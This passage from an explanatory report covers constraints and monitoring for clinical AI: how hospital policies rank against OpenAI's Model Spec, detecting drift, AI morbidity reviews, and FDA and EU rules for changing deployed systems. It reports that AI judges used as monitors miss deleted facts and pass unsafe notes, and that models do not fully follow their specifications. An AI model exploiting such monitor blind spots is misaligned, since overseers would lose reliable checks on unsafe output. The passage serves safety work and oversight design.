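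The hospital can give each document an expiry date and keep expired ones out of the search. But if the pharmacy is a month late in renewing its paracetamol policy, the model may fall back on the packet's 4,000 mg, which is worse for this patient than the expired rule. It would be safer to keep the policy in the search with a warning that it is overdue for review. When the hospital tests such a product, it should record separately whether the search found the right document and whether the model followed it, because the two failures have different remedies.

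### Local instructions inside OpenAI's limits

A local policy can also conflict with the limits set by the company that made the model. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. It released a new edition on 29 October 2026, alongside *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In a hospital, the "developer" is whoever builds the pharmacy's tool, and the nurse is a user.

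OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes two kinds of rule. *Hard rules* apply whatever a developer or user writes. Most are prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophes, direct physical harm or illegal acts. *Defaults* apply unless changed. Context can change some, such as tone, while others, such as objectivity, need an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found this ranking of instructions essentially unchanged.

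The pharmacy's policy therefore replaces any default caution about calculating doses, and the helpline's policy can make the model more cautious than the default, but neither can replace OpenAI's hard rules. These rules include extra protections for users under 18, which could conflict with the policy of a sexual health clinic that treats teenagers and wants frank answers. If they do conflict, the model should follow OpenAI's rule, and the clinic would have to have its staff answer those questions or use another model.

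Ranking instructions by source doesn't help with the pharmacy and the surgical ward, because both documents come from the hospital and have the same authority. It also doesn't make a model good at applying a policy. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which they understood OpenAI had trained to rank instructions this way. Its overall score fell from 0.281 to 0.222 when they gave it five worked examples to help it follow the configs.

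### A local rule that permits harm

Suppose someone updating the pharmacy's policy types 150 mg per kg instead of 15. For the 42 kg woman, a single dose becomes 6,300 mg, more than the packet's daily maximum for a healthy adult. The text is clear, current and written by the right department. A model that follows it exactly would give a dangerous answer, and a guard that uses the same policy would approve it.

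A broad hard rule against physical harm might stop this answer, but it can't replace a table of maximum doses. Other guidance in the new Spec is more relevant. Mowshowitz reports that it discusses at length following the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and asking when it isn't clear what someone wants. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". By this standard, the model should tell the nurse that the policy probably contains an error and that a pharmacist needs to check it, rather than print 6,300 mg or silently change the figure to 630.

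The Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which isn't evidence of how they do behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI's reasons include that training can't cover every situation and that a model can learn the right answer for the wrong reason. A hospital would be safer if a separate program blocked any dose above a maximum, and if someone other than the person who maintains the model's policy maintained that maximum, so that one typing error couldn't change both.

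The developer's limits can change too. Mowshowitz points out that the new Spec, when explaining the purpose of the highest-ranking rules, puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on private information and breaking the law. It also moves the rule on controlling side effects down to a level that users can override. He dislikes both changes, though he relays a view that the second makes no practical difference. A hospital that relies on one of these limits can't assume the next edition will keep it.

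### The case for fixed limits and the case for local discretion

OpenAI argues for detailed rules partly because a model has only the information in the conversation, which rarely includes the person's full situation or what they will do with the answer. A fixed rule is more predictable than a fresh judgement each time. It also applies even when the local policy is carelessly or maliciously written, and a developer can test one rule far more thoroughly than the policies of thousands of hospitals. The *SafePyramid* results strengthen this case, since a limit will sometimes fail if it depends on the model interpreting a complicated policy correctly.

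But the hospital has much of the information the model lacks. OpenAI also accepts that the model rarely has information about outside safeguards, such as a pharmacist who checks every order. An answer that would be reckless on a helpline may be reasonable in a hospital with that check. In an earlier edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) conceded that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

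A morphine dose that could stop the breathing of someone who has never taken the drug may be routine for a cancer patient who has taken it for months. If the developer set a fixed maximum dose low enough to protect the first patient, it would leave the second in pain.

Fixed limits are therefore better justified for acts that no hospital has a good reason to allow, such as helping someone build a bomb. For doses, the developer should leave the limits to the hospital and make sure the model reports missing facts and apparent errors. The hospital's pharmacists can then set an outer limit for each group of patients and have ordinary software enforce it.

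Zhang and colleagues want the model's provider to review each institution's config before the model uses it, change it if necessary, and give the institution's users access only to the adapted model. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard can skip this review, because anyone can download the model and supply any policy. A provider's reviewer would probably notice a config that allowed instructions for making weapons, but would need to know how doctors prescribe paracetamol to notice that the pharmacy had written 150 instead of 15.

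## How a hospital can tell that a constraint no longer fits

A second pharmacist might spot that a policy says 150 where it should say 15, but a limit that has become wrong since the hospital set it is harder to spot because its text hasn't changed. At one breast-screening site, an AI tool began to flag nearly half of all mammograms for recall, three times its earlier rate. Nobody had changed the tool or its threshold, but a software upgrade to the site's mammography system had altered the contrast of the images. Staff recalibrated the threshold for the new software, and the recall rate returned to normal.

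The Royal College of Radiologists includes the case, from a 2023 study by de Vries and colleagues, in its 2026 guidance for UK hospitals that already use AI on medical images, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. The case is an example of *drift*, a change over time in patients, data, practice or the system itself that alters performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning doesn't, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something else, for instance after a new guideline changes how doctors treat people.

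A constraint can also be wrong without any drift. The 95 mmHg ceiling was wrong for the woman with arterial spasm from the day the developers wrote it, so a monitor that compares this month with last month would not detect the error.

### Who keeps watch, and what they write down

The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to put one named person in charge of monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. A local protocol should state who carries out the audits and who receives the results. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for surveillance of the product. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, divide the work similarly for generative AI in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026). Developers track drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt a tool check that it is safe in their workflow.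 This makes sense because a developer can compare many hospitals but won't hear that one unit has changed its blood pressure protocol. However, each side may assume that the other is checking for problems.

Since October 2024, UK radiation regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must give each product's company, brand name and current version, the year it was first installed and the year the current version went into use. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests listing other AI devices too.

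This record is of little help in finding a constraint that no longer fits. With only the year, a department can't tell whether a problem began before or after an update in March, and none of the five items records the threshold or which patients the tool may be used on. A department should also record each limit's value, its date, the reason for it, who approved it and the assumptions behind it. At the screening site, one such assumption would have been the version of the mammography software.

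The Royal College of Radiologists sorts what to monitor into people, process and product. A department checks whether staff use the tool as intended, whether the tool processes every scan it should and returns results in time, and whether the findings are accurate. It also puts questions to the supplier:

- How does the supplier detect a decline in performance, and does it report results by age, sex and ethnicity?
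- How does it announce updates, and does it test the tool again after an update or when a hospital buys a new scanner?
- Does it collect incidents from all its customers and pass them on?

The question about incidents may matter most for rare failures. A hospital that sees one odd case a year can't find a pattern, but a supplier that serves 200 hospitals might see enough cases to find one.

### Auditing a tool that looks for collapsed lungs

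The guidance includes a model audit for a tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The department first runs the audit in shadow mode, with the AI's results hidden from clinicians, and repeats it once the tool is live.

In the simple version, staff take every X-ray that the AI flagged for pneumothorax and check the image and the radiologist's report. This gives the positive predictive value but can't find cases the AI missed, because nobody looks at the unflagged X-rays. In the fuller version, a program searches all the reports for pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares them with the AI's findings. A radiologist then settles the disagreements. The department can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and how much the AI might add. If there were 100 confirmed cases and the AI flagged four that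 the original reports had missed, its "enhanced detection rate" is 4%.

The fuller audit can still miss errors because it counts a case as correct whenever the AI and the report agree. If both missed the same collapsed lung, the audit records a true negative. Once the tool is live, radiologists may have seen its answer before writing their reports, so agreement could rise because they defer to it. To find errors that both made, someone needs to reread a random sample of the X-rays that both called normal.

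The Royal College of Radiologists suggests, as an example, that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits could trigger a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. How strongly that rise suggests a real change depends on the number of X-rays in each audit. With 100 per audit, disagreements would rise from three to eight, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six even if the underlying rate had stayed at about 5.5%. With 1,000 per audit, chance would almost never produce a rise from 3% to 8%. The college leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each department.

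### What each measurement can hide

Inputs are the quickest to monitor, because a hospital can compare this month's ages, blood results or scanner types with last year's without waiting for patient outcomes. But inputs can change harmlessly, and they can stay the same while a new treatment changes what they mean. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found several such mismatches. Kore and colleagues detected clinically meaningful drift in imaging data with no obvious fall in overall performance. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model whose performance held steady while its clinical setting changed.

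A hospital can check a tool's outputs nearly as quickly. The mammography problem was visible in the recall rate before anyone had to confirm a diagnosis. However, a tool may flag more patients because more of them are ill, and the number it flags can stay the same even when it flags the wrong patients.

A falling number of overrides is just as ambiguous. The tool may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking it.

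Patients' outcomes are closest to what the hospital cares about, but they arrive late. The AI Clinician's measure of success was survival at 90 days, so a hospital using it would wait three months to learn whether today's advice worked. Successful alerts also change the outcomes used to judge them, as with the sepsis alerts. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of them, the records show ten true alerts instead of 40. According to El Arab and colleagues, Kim and colleagues showed that this feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that monitoring that accounts for it can prevent harmful retraining.

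Incident reports depend on someone noticing the problem and describing it properly. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the adverse-event reports in the FDA's public database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information in these reports is missing, and the rest is often inaccurate or vague. A device with few reports may be safe, or its users may not have connected any harm with the software.

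### Tests with a stated error rate

Dolin and colleagues object that hospitals mostly monitor by hand, now and then, and after something has gone wrong. They want formal tests instead, with a known rate of false alarms and a known chance of missing a real change. One test asks whether the data have changed. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital is willing to accept:

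*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

Here *M*₀ is performance before deployment, *M*₁ is performance now, and *τ* is the largest acceptable drop. A hospital can also test *M*₁ against a fixed minimum.

A hospital might require its sepsis alert to catch at least 60% of cases. It could check 100 patients with sepsis and raise an alarm if the alert flagged 51 or fewer. If the true sensitivity is still 60%, this check will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. It will also miss a serious decline, to 50% sensitivity, about 38% of the time. The hospital needs about 150 cases for an 80% chance of catching that decline with a 5% false-alarm rate. The small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study each saw about nine sepsis cases a month, so one of them would need about 16 months to collect enough.

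The test for an unacceptable drop cannot show that a system still works, although Dolin and colleagues describe it as a way to demonstrate sustained performance. The test assumes that performance is acceptable and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence, so a hospital with few cases will get few alarms however the system is performing. To show that the system still works, the hospital would have to assume that sensitivity is too low and require strong evidence that it is not. That would suit a safety constraint better, but small hospitals would be unable to prove much.

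Someone must also establish which patients had sepsis, which takes expert time. Dolin and colleagues suggest having experts label the most informative cases first, or using substitutes such as billing codes, though they warn that substitutes can be noisy and can themselves become less reliable. They reject continually updating a system on new data as an alternative to testing, partly because the system can fit random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. They argue for a method but don't report a hospital using it, and they don't cover generative models.

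### Twelve chances of a false alarm

A known error rate for one test doesn't stay the same when the hospital repeats the test. Suppose a department tests a tool every month, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent. The chance of getting through the year without a false alarm is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

So a tool that hasn't changed has a 46% chance of setting off an alarm within a year. If the department tests 20 things each month, such as different scanners and age groups, it should expect about 12 false alarms a year.

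The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 12 tests, each one gets 0.05 / 12, or about 0.42%, and the chance of any false alarm in the year becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05/12)¹² ≈ 0.049

The correction also holds when the tests aren't independent, which is useful because monthly tests usually share the same baseline. But it makes real changes harder to detect. In the sepsis example, a single test now needs about 290 cases instead of 150 to have an 80% chance of catching a fall from 60% to 50%. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control the share of alarms that are false, which suits a hospital running many tests at once. A department can also run fewer tests by checking only for the failures that would do the most harm.

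### A rule that is wrong for 20 patients in 10,000

No correction for repeated testing helps if the hospital tracks a measure that doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a system gives bad advice to 5% of a hospital's 10,000 patients, and a new rule then makes its advice wrong for all 20 patients with arterial spasm. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.19%. That change is too small to distinguish from random variation, which is about 0.2 percentage points in a sample of that size.

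Breaking results down by group helps when the data show who belongs to the group. Dolin and colleagues propose that a program search for the group above a minimum size whose results have declined most. But a group of 20 patients may be too small, and the program can't define the group if nobody has recorded the spasm in a form it can use. Reading random records is also unlikely to find these patients, since a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including any of the 20. The hospital is more likely to find them if it starts from a single case that went wrong.

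### Reviews of single failures

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where a team reviews a death or complication to learn from it without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of conference for errors and near-misses involving AI.

A clinician first reports what they gave the system, what it returned, what a safe answer would have been and what they did next. Staff save the evidence early because a supplier's update to the model may make the answer impossible to reproduce. If they can, investigators then add the software version, the settings, the source of the data and whether the clinician used the system for its approved purpose. A panel of clinicians, safety staff and informatics specialists decides what went wrong and assigns someone a corrective action with a deadline.

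One of the paper's examples shows how the panel sorts each case under four headings. A doctor asks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's pill bottle says to take methotrexate daily, and her old records don't give a frequency. The model recommends refilling the prescription for daily use, although methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly and taking it every day can kill.

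- *Trigger:* incomplete records and a wrong label on the bottle.
- *Mechanism:* the model relied on the label and missed a well-known hazard.
- *Clinical pathway:* an unsafe prescription, if the doctor accepts the advice.
- *Corrective action:* an ordinary program that checks how often methotrexate is to be taken, plus a pharmacist's review.

The same headings would fit the woman with arterial spasm. The trigger is her doctors' order to keep her blood pressure high, the mechanism is that the AI Clinician never receives the order, and the pathway is advice to cut her vasopressor. The panel could have the system withhold its advice whenever such an order is active. Starting from this one report, the panel could then search the records for other patients with a burst aneurysm and find the rest of the 20.

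Mui and colleagues applied the headings to five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. Both had co-written the paper, so this is weak evidence that other panels would agree. No hospital has yet tested the process prospectively. The process also depends on a clinician recognising that the AI contributed, which is least likely when the advice looks ordinary. In all five cases, the proposed remedy includes at least one new check, flag or review. A hospital that adds more after every meeting could end up with the alarm burden that staff already complain about, so the panel should also be able to remove checks.

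### When another model does the checking

Clinicians can't read everything a language model writes. One supplier's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Some developers and hospitals therefore use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) analyses what can go wrong.

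In the paper's main example, an AI-written note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returned. A judge passes the note because the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions. Adding that criterion may not be enough. In one study the paper cites, eight judge designs usually noticed when researchers had added or altered a fact, but did barely better than guessing when a fact had been deleted. This suggests that a judge may also fail to notice missing context.

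High agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge agrees with a panel of clinicians on 90 of 100 notes, but passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones. The judge has caught 45 of the unsafe notes if there were 50, but none if there were only five. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children, judges that were asked for a simple pass or fail approved 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

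Monitoring with a judge is also difficult because both the judge and the system it grades can change. The judge's supplier may update the underlying model, or staff may reword its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that made such a change could wrongly conclude that errors in its notes had increased eightfold.

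Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend two checks together. The hospital has the judge regrade a fixed set of old notes that clinicians have already labelled, and has clinicians grade a fresh sample of new notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The combination helps to locate the change:

| Judge's verdicts on the old notes | Clinicians' error rate on new notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
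| Same | Same | No sign of change |
| Different | Same | The judge has changed |
| Same | Higher | The note-writing system or the patients have changed |
| Different | Higher | Probably both |

They also propose tracking how often clinicians and the judge disagree with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures that no single month would reveal. In a simple version, the running total after month *t* is

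*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the number of disagreements that month and *k* is an allowance slightly above the normal number. Say that three disagreements in 100 notes is normal, *k* is 5 and the alarm sounds above 6. Monthly counts of 4, 6, 7, 6 and 8 give totals of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the alarm comes in the fifth month. A lower alarm level would catch the change sooner but give more false alarms.

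A hospital that charts disagreements still needs clinicians to grade some notes. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the rest typically used three.

### How much monitoring happens

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure comes from the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Of these summaries, 62 contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Such a study is not the same as a surveillance plan, and a manufacturer could have a plan that isn't in the summary. The count also concerns manufacturers, so it can't show how many hospitals monitor the tools they use.

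El Arab and colleagues report that Hwang and colleagues found that hospitals differ substantially in how they evaluate AI and monitor it after implementation. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies relevant to US hospitals in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and found too little continuous monitoring and a failure to check for bias in subgroups.

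Evidence from systems in routine use is scarce. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and included 18 studies, only some of which monitored a live system. Most of the studies came from rich countries, and radiology was over-represented. The search excluded hospitals' internal reports, which may contain much of this work. A companion paper, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), examined 25 existing reviews. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but had no settled standard for when a hospital should act or what it should do. Some of them may draw on the same sources, so their agreement may rest on less evidence than it appears to.

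Individual hospitals do learn from using AI systems in practice. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one British hospital trust studied cases in which clinicians and a fracture-detection system disagreed. The trust turned the gaps it found into a checklist and began using it in other AI projects, though nobody has independently validated the checklist.

### From a warning sign to a decision

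When a signal appears, the hospital should investigate before it changes the limit, for the reasons Swaminathan and colleagues gave against automatic adjustment. Staff can start by checking the inventory for recent changes to software, scanners, laboratory methods or protocols. If the tool itself has changed, they can run the same scans through both versions. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a department that did this after an update to a program that measures lung nodules. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The comparison quickly gave evidence of a problem, but it couldn't show which version was right.

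Meanwhile, the hospital can restrict the tool to patients for whom it still seems sound. In a hypothetical case from the same guidance, an AI system designed only for adults moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours because the radiographer, who had noticed the bleed, assumed that the AI would flag it. The department keeps the system for adults and sends every child's scan to the top of the list. This rule is crude, and an adult emergency may sometimes wait behind a child's normal scan, but it is still a good rule if few children come in, because it doesn't rely on the AI or on anyone's memory.

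The investigation should determine what to revise. The mammography tool needed a new threshold, but the AI Clinician needs the pressure order as an additional input, because no single number could replace 95. The hospital may need the manufacturer's help or a regulator's permission to make either kind of change.

A revised limit then needs a test on cases that weren't used to choose it, since a threshold fitted to May's mammograms will look good on those mammograms even if it works poorly on others. For changes guided by an AI judge, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on a sealed set of cases, with assessors who don't know which version is which. They also want the hospital or developer to decide beforehand what result would make it go back to the old version. Both steps are sensible for a change of threshold too.

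If staff can't find the cause, or the tool is now safe for too few patients to be worth running, the hospital should withdraw it. The Royal College of Radiologists also lists temporary suspension as a possible response during a review. Switching a tool off has its own risk, because staff may have stopped doing the check it replaced. The radiographer in the hypothetical case would have to know that flagging a bleed was part of the job again.

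A manufacturer's recall is not a substitute for the hospital's own checks. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023 were later recalled. A tool that works well in most hospitals may never be recalled, even if its limit is wrong for one hospital's patients.

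## Who may change a deployed medical system

A hospital can know how a limit should change but lack the authority to change it. The FDA authorises a medical device in one form and for a stated use, based on evidence from the manufacturer, but the hospitals that buy it may each need a slightly different form. A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For devices cleared because they resemble an existing one, this rule is in 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3).

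The rule doesn't cover every AI system in a hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some health care applications of AI as medical devices.

### Locked algorithms

The simplest way for a manufacturer to avoid another review is to *lock* the algorithm at deployment. A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same inputs until the manufacturer releases a new version. Hospitals therefore use the version that the manufacturer tested, and investigators can rerun a case that went wrong and get the same result. But a locked system stays fitted to its original data, even after a hospital has evidence that its own patients differ from those in the data.

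A locked device can still have settings. If the FDA authorises a device with an adjustable alert threshold, a hospital doesn't alter the device by choosing a value within the permitted range. However, a setting can't give the system information it lacks, such as a pressure order.

### Permission in advance

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan together, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

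The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The FDA's August 2025 edition of this guidance is now the current one, and it keeps the same three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will apply everywhere. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test.
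- The *modification protocol* covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the new version, including how users will find out about it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

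The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If it only limited each update to a loss of two percentage points of sensitivity from the previous version, five passing updates could take a system from 90% to 80%. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would keep sensitivity at or above 88%.

The guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded" and could seize it or seek an injunction.

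### The FDA's intensive care example

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from an intensive care monitor, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms and keep its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's.

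The FDA uses letters for the values, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is five points. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 400 episodes of instability, and it catches 356, or 89%. If the original 90% is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity runs from about 86% to 92%. The lower end is above 85%, so the model passes this part of the test. If it had caught 89 out of 100 episodes, the measured sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would run from about 83% to 95% and the model would fail.

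If false alarms have also fallen enough, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version.

In another version of the example, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. This could be very useful, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise this ability. That requirement seems right, because doctors might treat patients because of a prediction, and some of those patients would never have become unstable.

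The retraining in this example is a uniform change: every hospital gets the same update. An average result can hide a loss at some of them. Suppose 300 of the 400 test episodes come from general units and 100 from neurological units, and the original model caught 90% in both. The retrained model catches 279 in the general units (93%) and 77 in the neurological units. The total is still 356, so the update passes, even though sensitivity in the neurological units has dropped 13 points. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will identify changes in patient subgroups. A plan could address this by setting a separate pass mark for each type of unit.

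A uniform update can also make a hospital's own settings unsuitable. For example, a sepsis alert threshold chosen for one model may not suit a retrained version. Hospitals therefore need notice of an update and time to test it. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users can opt out of an update and whether there is a plan to reverse one, but this doesn't give hospitals a right to refuse updates.

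### Changes for one site or one patient

A plan can also include *local adaptation*, a change made to a deployed system for one site or patient rather than for all users. The manufacturer has to describe the local factors that would justify the change.

The FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. When the manufacturer first applied, it had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so its plan allows retraining for these patients at particular sites. The plan states how precise the new recommendations must be, and the manufacturer checks them against patient outcomes and adverse events. The manufacturer installs the retrained model only at those sites, and the labelling explains how the model accounts for local experience.

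The FDA also describes a scenario in which a manufacturer retrains the model but can't use the planned *reference standard*, the method for deciding the right answer. The manufacturer uses a different one and therefore needs a new authorisation, although the change itself was in the plan. This could easily happen with local adaptations, because hospitals define and record conditions differently. For example, a plan that relies on one definition of sepsis may be unusable in a hospital whose records don't support that definition.

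The insulin monitor described earlier learns its thresholds for each patient, but nobody could collect hundreds of dangerous episodes from one patient to test them. A plan would probably have to require testing the learning procedure on many patients and set outer bounds on the thresholds the procedure may produce. The FDA suggests such bounds for updates that software makes automatically.

The 95 mmHg ceiling could have a plan too. At hospitals with a written protocol, the plan might allow the manufacturer to replace the ceiling with a limit based on the patient's current pressure order. The manufacturer would test the change on past patients who had such orders. This looks workable, as long as someone thinks of arterial spasm before the manufacturer applies.

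### What a plan can't cover

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for). In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it also detects collapsed lungs. It does this just as accurately, but the new function needs a new authorisation. In another, a manufacturer wants to advertise better shoulder ultrasound results in a subgroup of children. The device's indications already include these children, but the plan doesn't mention the change, so the manufacturer must apply again.

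The more serious limitation is that a plan can't cover needs nobody foresaw. Because it is also written in advance, it can leave out the same exceptions as the original safety limit. A manufacturer that learns of a new exception can amend the plan, but the amendment will generally need a new authorisation. Broad permission to "adapt to local practice" would avoid this delay, but nobody could test the resulting changes beforehand, and the FDA's review would mean little.

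A plan also gives hospitals no power to demand a change. The FDA doesn't count it as a deviation if a manufacturer never makes the changes in its plan. If only 20 patients a year in a large hospital have arterial spasm, the manufacturer may decide that the work isn't worth the cost. The hospital can still protect those patients from bad advice by not using the system for them, but that doesn't get them good advice.

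### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets separate duties for the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A hospital is usually a deployer. Under Article 6(1) of the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the device.

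Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality system, have the system assessed and monitor it after sale. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

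These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act has a provision similar to the American plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that continue to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

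The same definition helps to decide when a hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties. Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of one that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The table shows how these rules apply to changes like those in earlier cases.

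| What the hospital does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Chooses an alert threshold within the range in the instructions | Remains a deployer |
| Retrains a model on its own records, as the provider's assessment foresaw | Remains a deployer |
| Adds its own rule that changes the doses a sepsis adviser recommends | May become the provider if the assessment didn't foresee the change and it affects compliance |
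| Writes local guidelines into a general-purpose model and uses it to advise on treatment | May become the provider, because it has given the model a medical purpose |

Hospitals also have to address the question before 2028, because Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) already applies. Under that article, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

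These rules discourage careless changes but may also discourage careful ones. A hospital that lacks the staff to handle a provider's duties might leave a bad limit in place to avoid taking them on. Article 25(2) helps somewhat by requiring the original provider to cooperate and supply information and technical access. Providers could help more by including a wider range of local options in the first assessment, so that hospitals can use them without becoming providers.

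The American guidance is for manufacturers and leaves unclear when a hospital becomes one. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. This could help a teaching hospital with its own developers, but a small hospital that buys all its software would gain little.

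### The ECRI and FDA monitoring project

Regulators also need to learn how devices perform after authorisation. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, announced an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract on 3 December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework and measure performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value.

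Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the participating hospitals will form an advisory group and that recruitment will run until March 2027. The project will analyse 12 months of data and publish its results on interactive dashboards.

Comparing hospitals should help find the source of a problem. If a device gets worse everywhere after an update, the update is the likely cause. If it gets worse in only one hospital, staff there should check their scanners and protocols. But hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better data than those that don't, so the results could look too favourable. A national dashboard could also miss errors that affect only a few patients in each hospital.

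ECRI has extended its problem-reporting network, which dates from 1972, to cover AI. In an ECRI survey, 9% of respondents reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This survey can't give the rate of harm because it counts people who noticed an error, not how often they used AI.

Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide who has authority over a system before they introduce it. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Different people can make these decisions. For instance, a nurse may need to override a pump at night, while the decision to restart it could wait for an engineer and a senior doctor.

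### Vendors know the model, hospitals know the setting

The FDA has asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Manufacturers and hospitals gave different answers.

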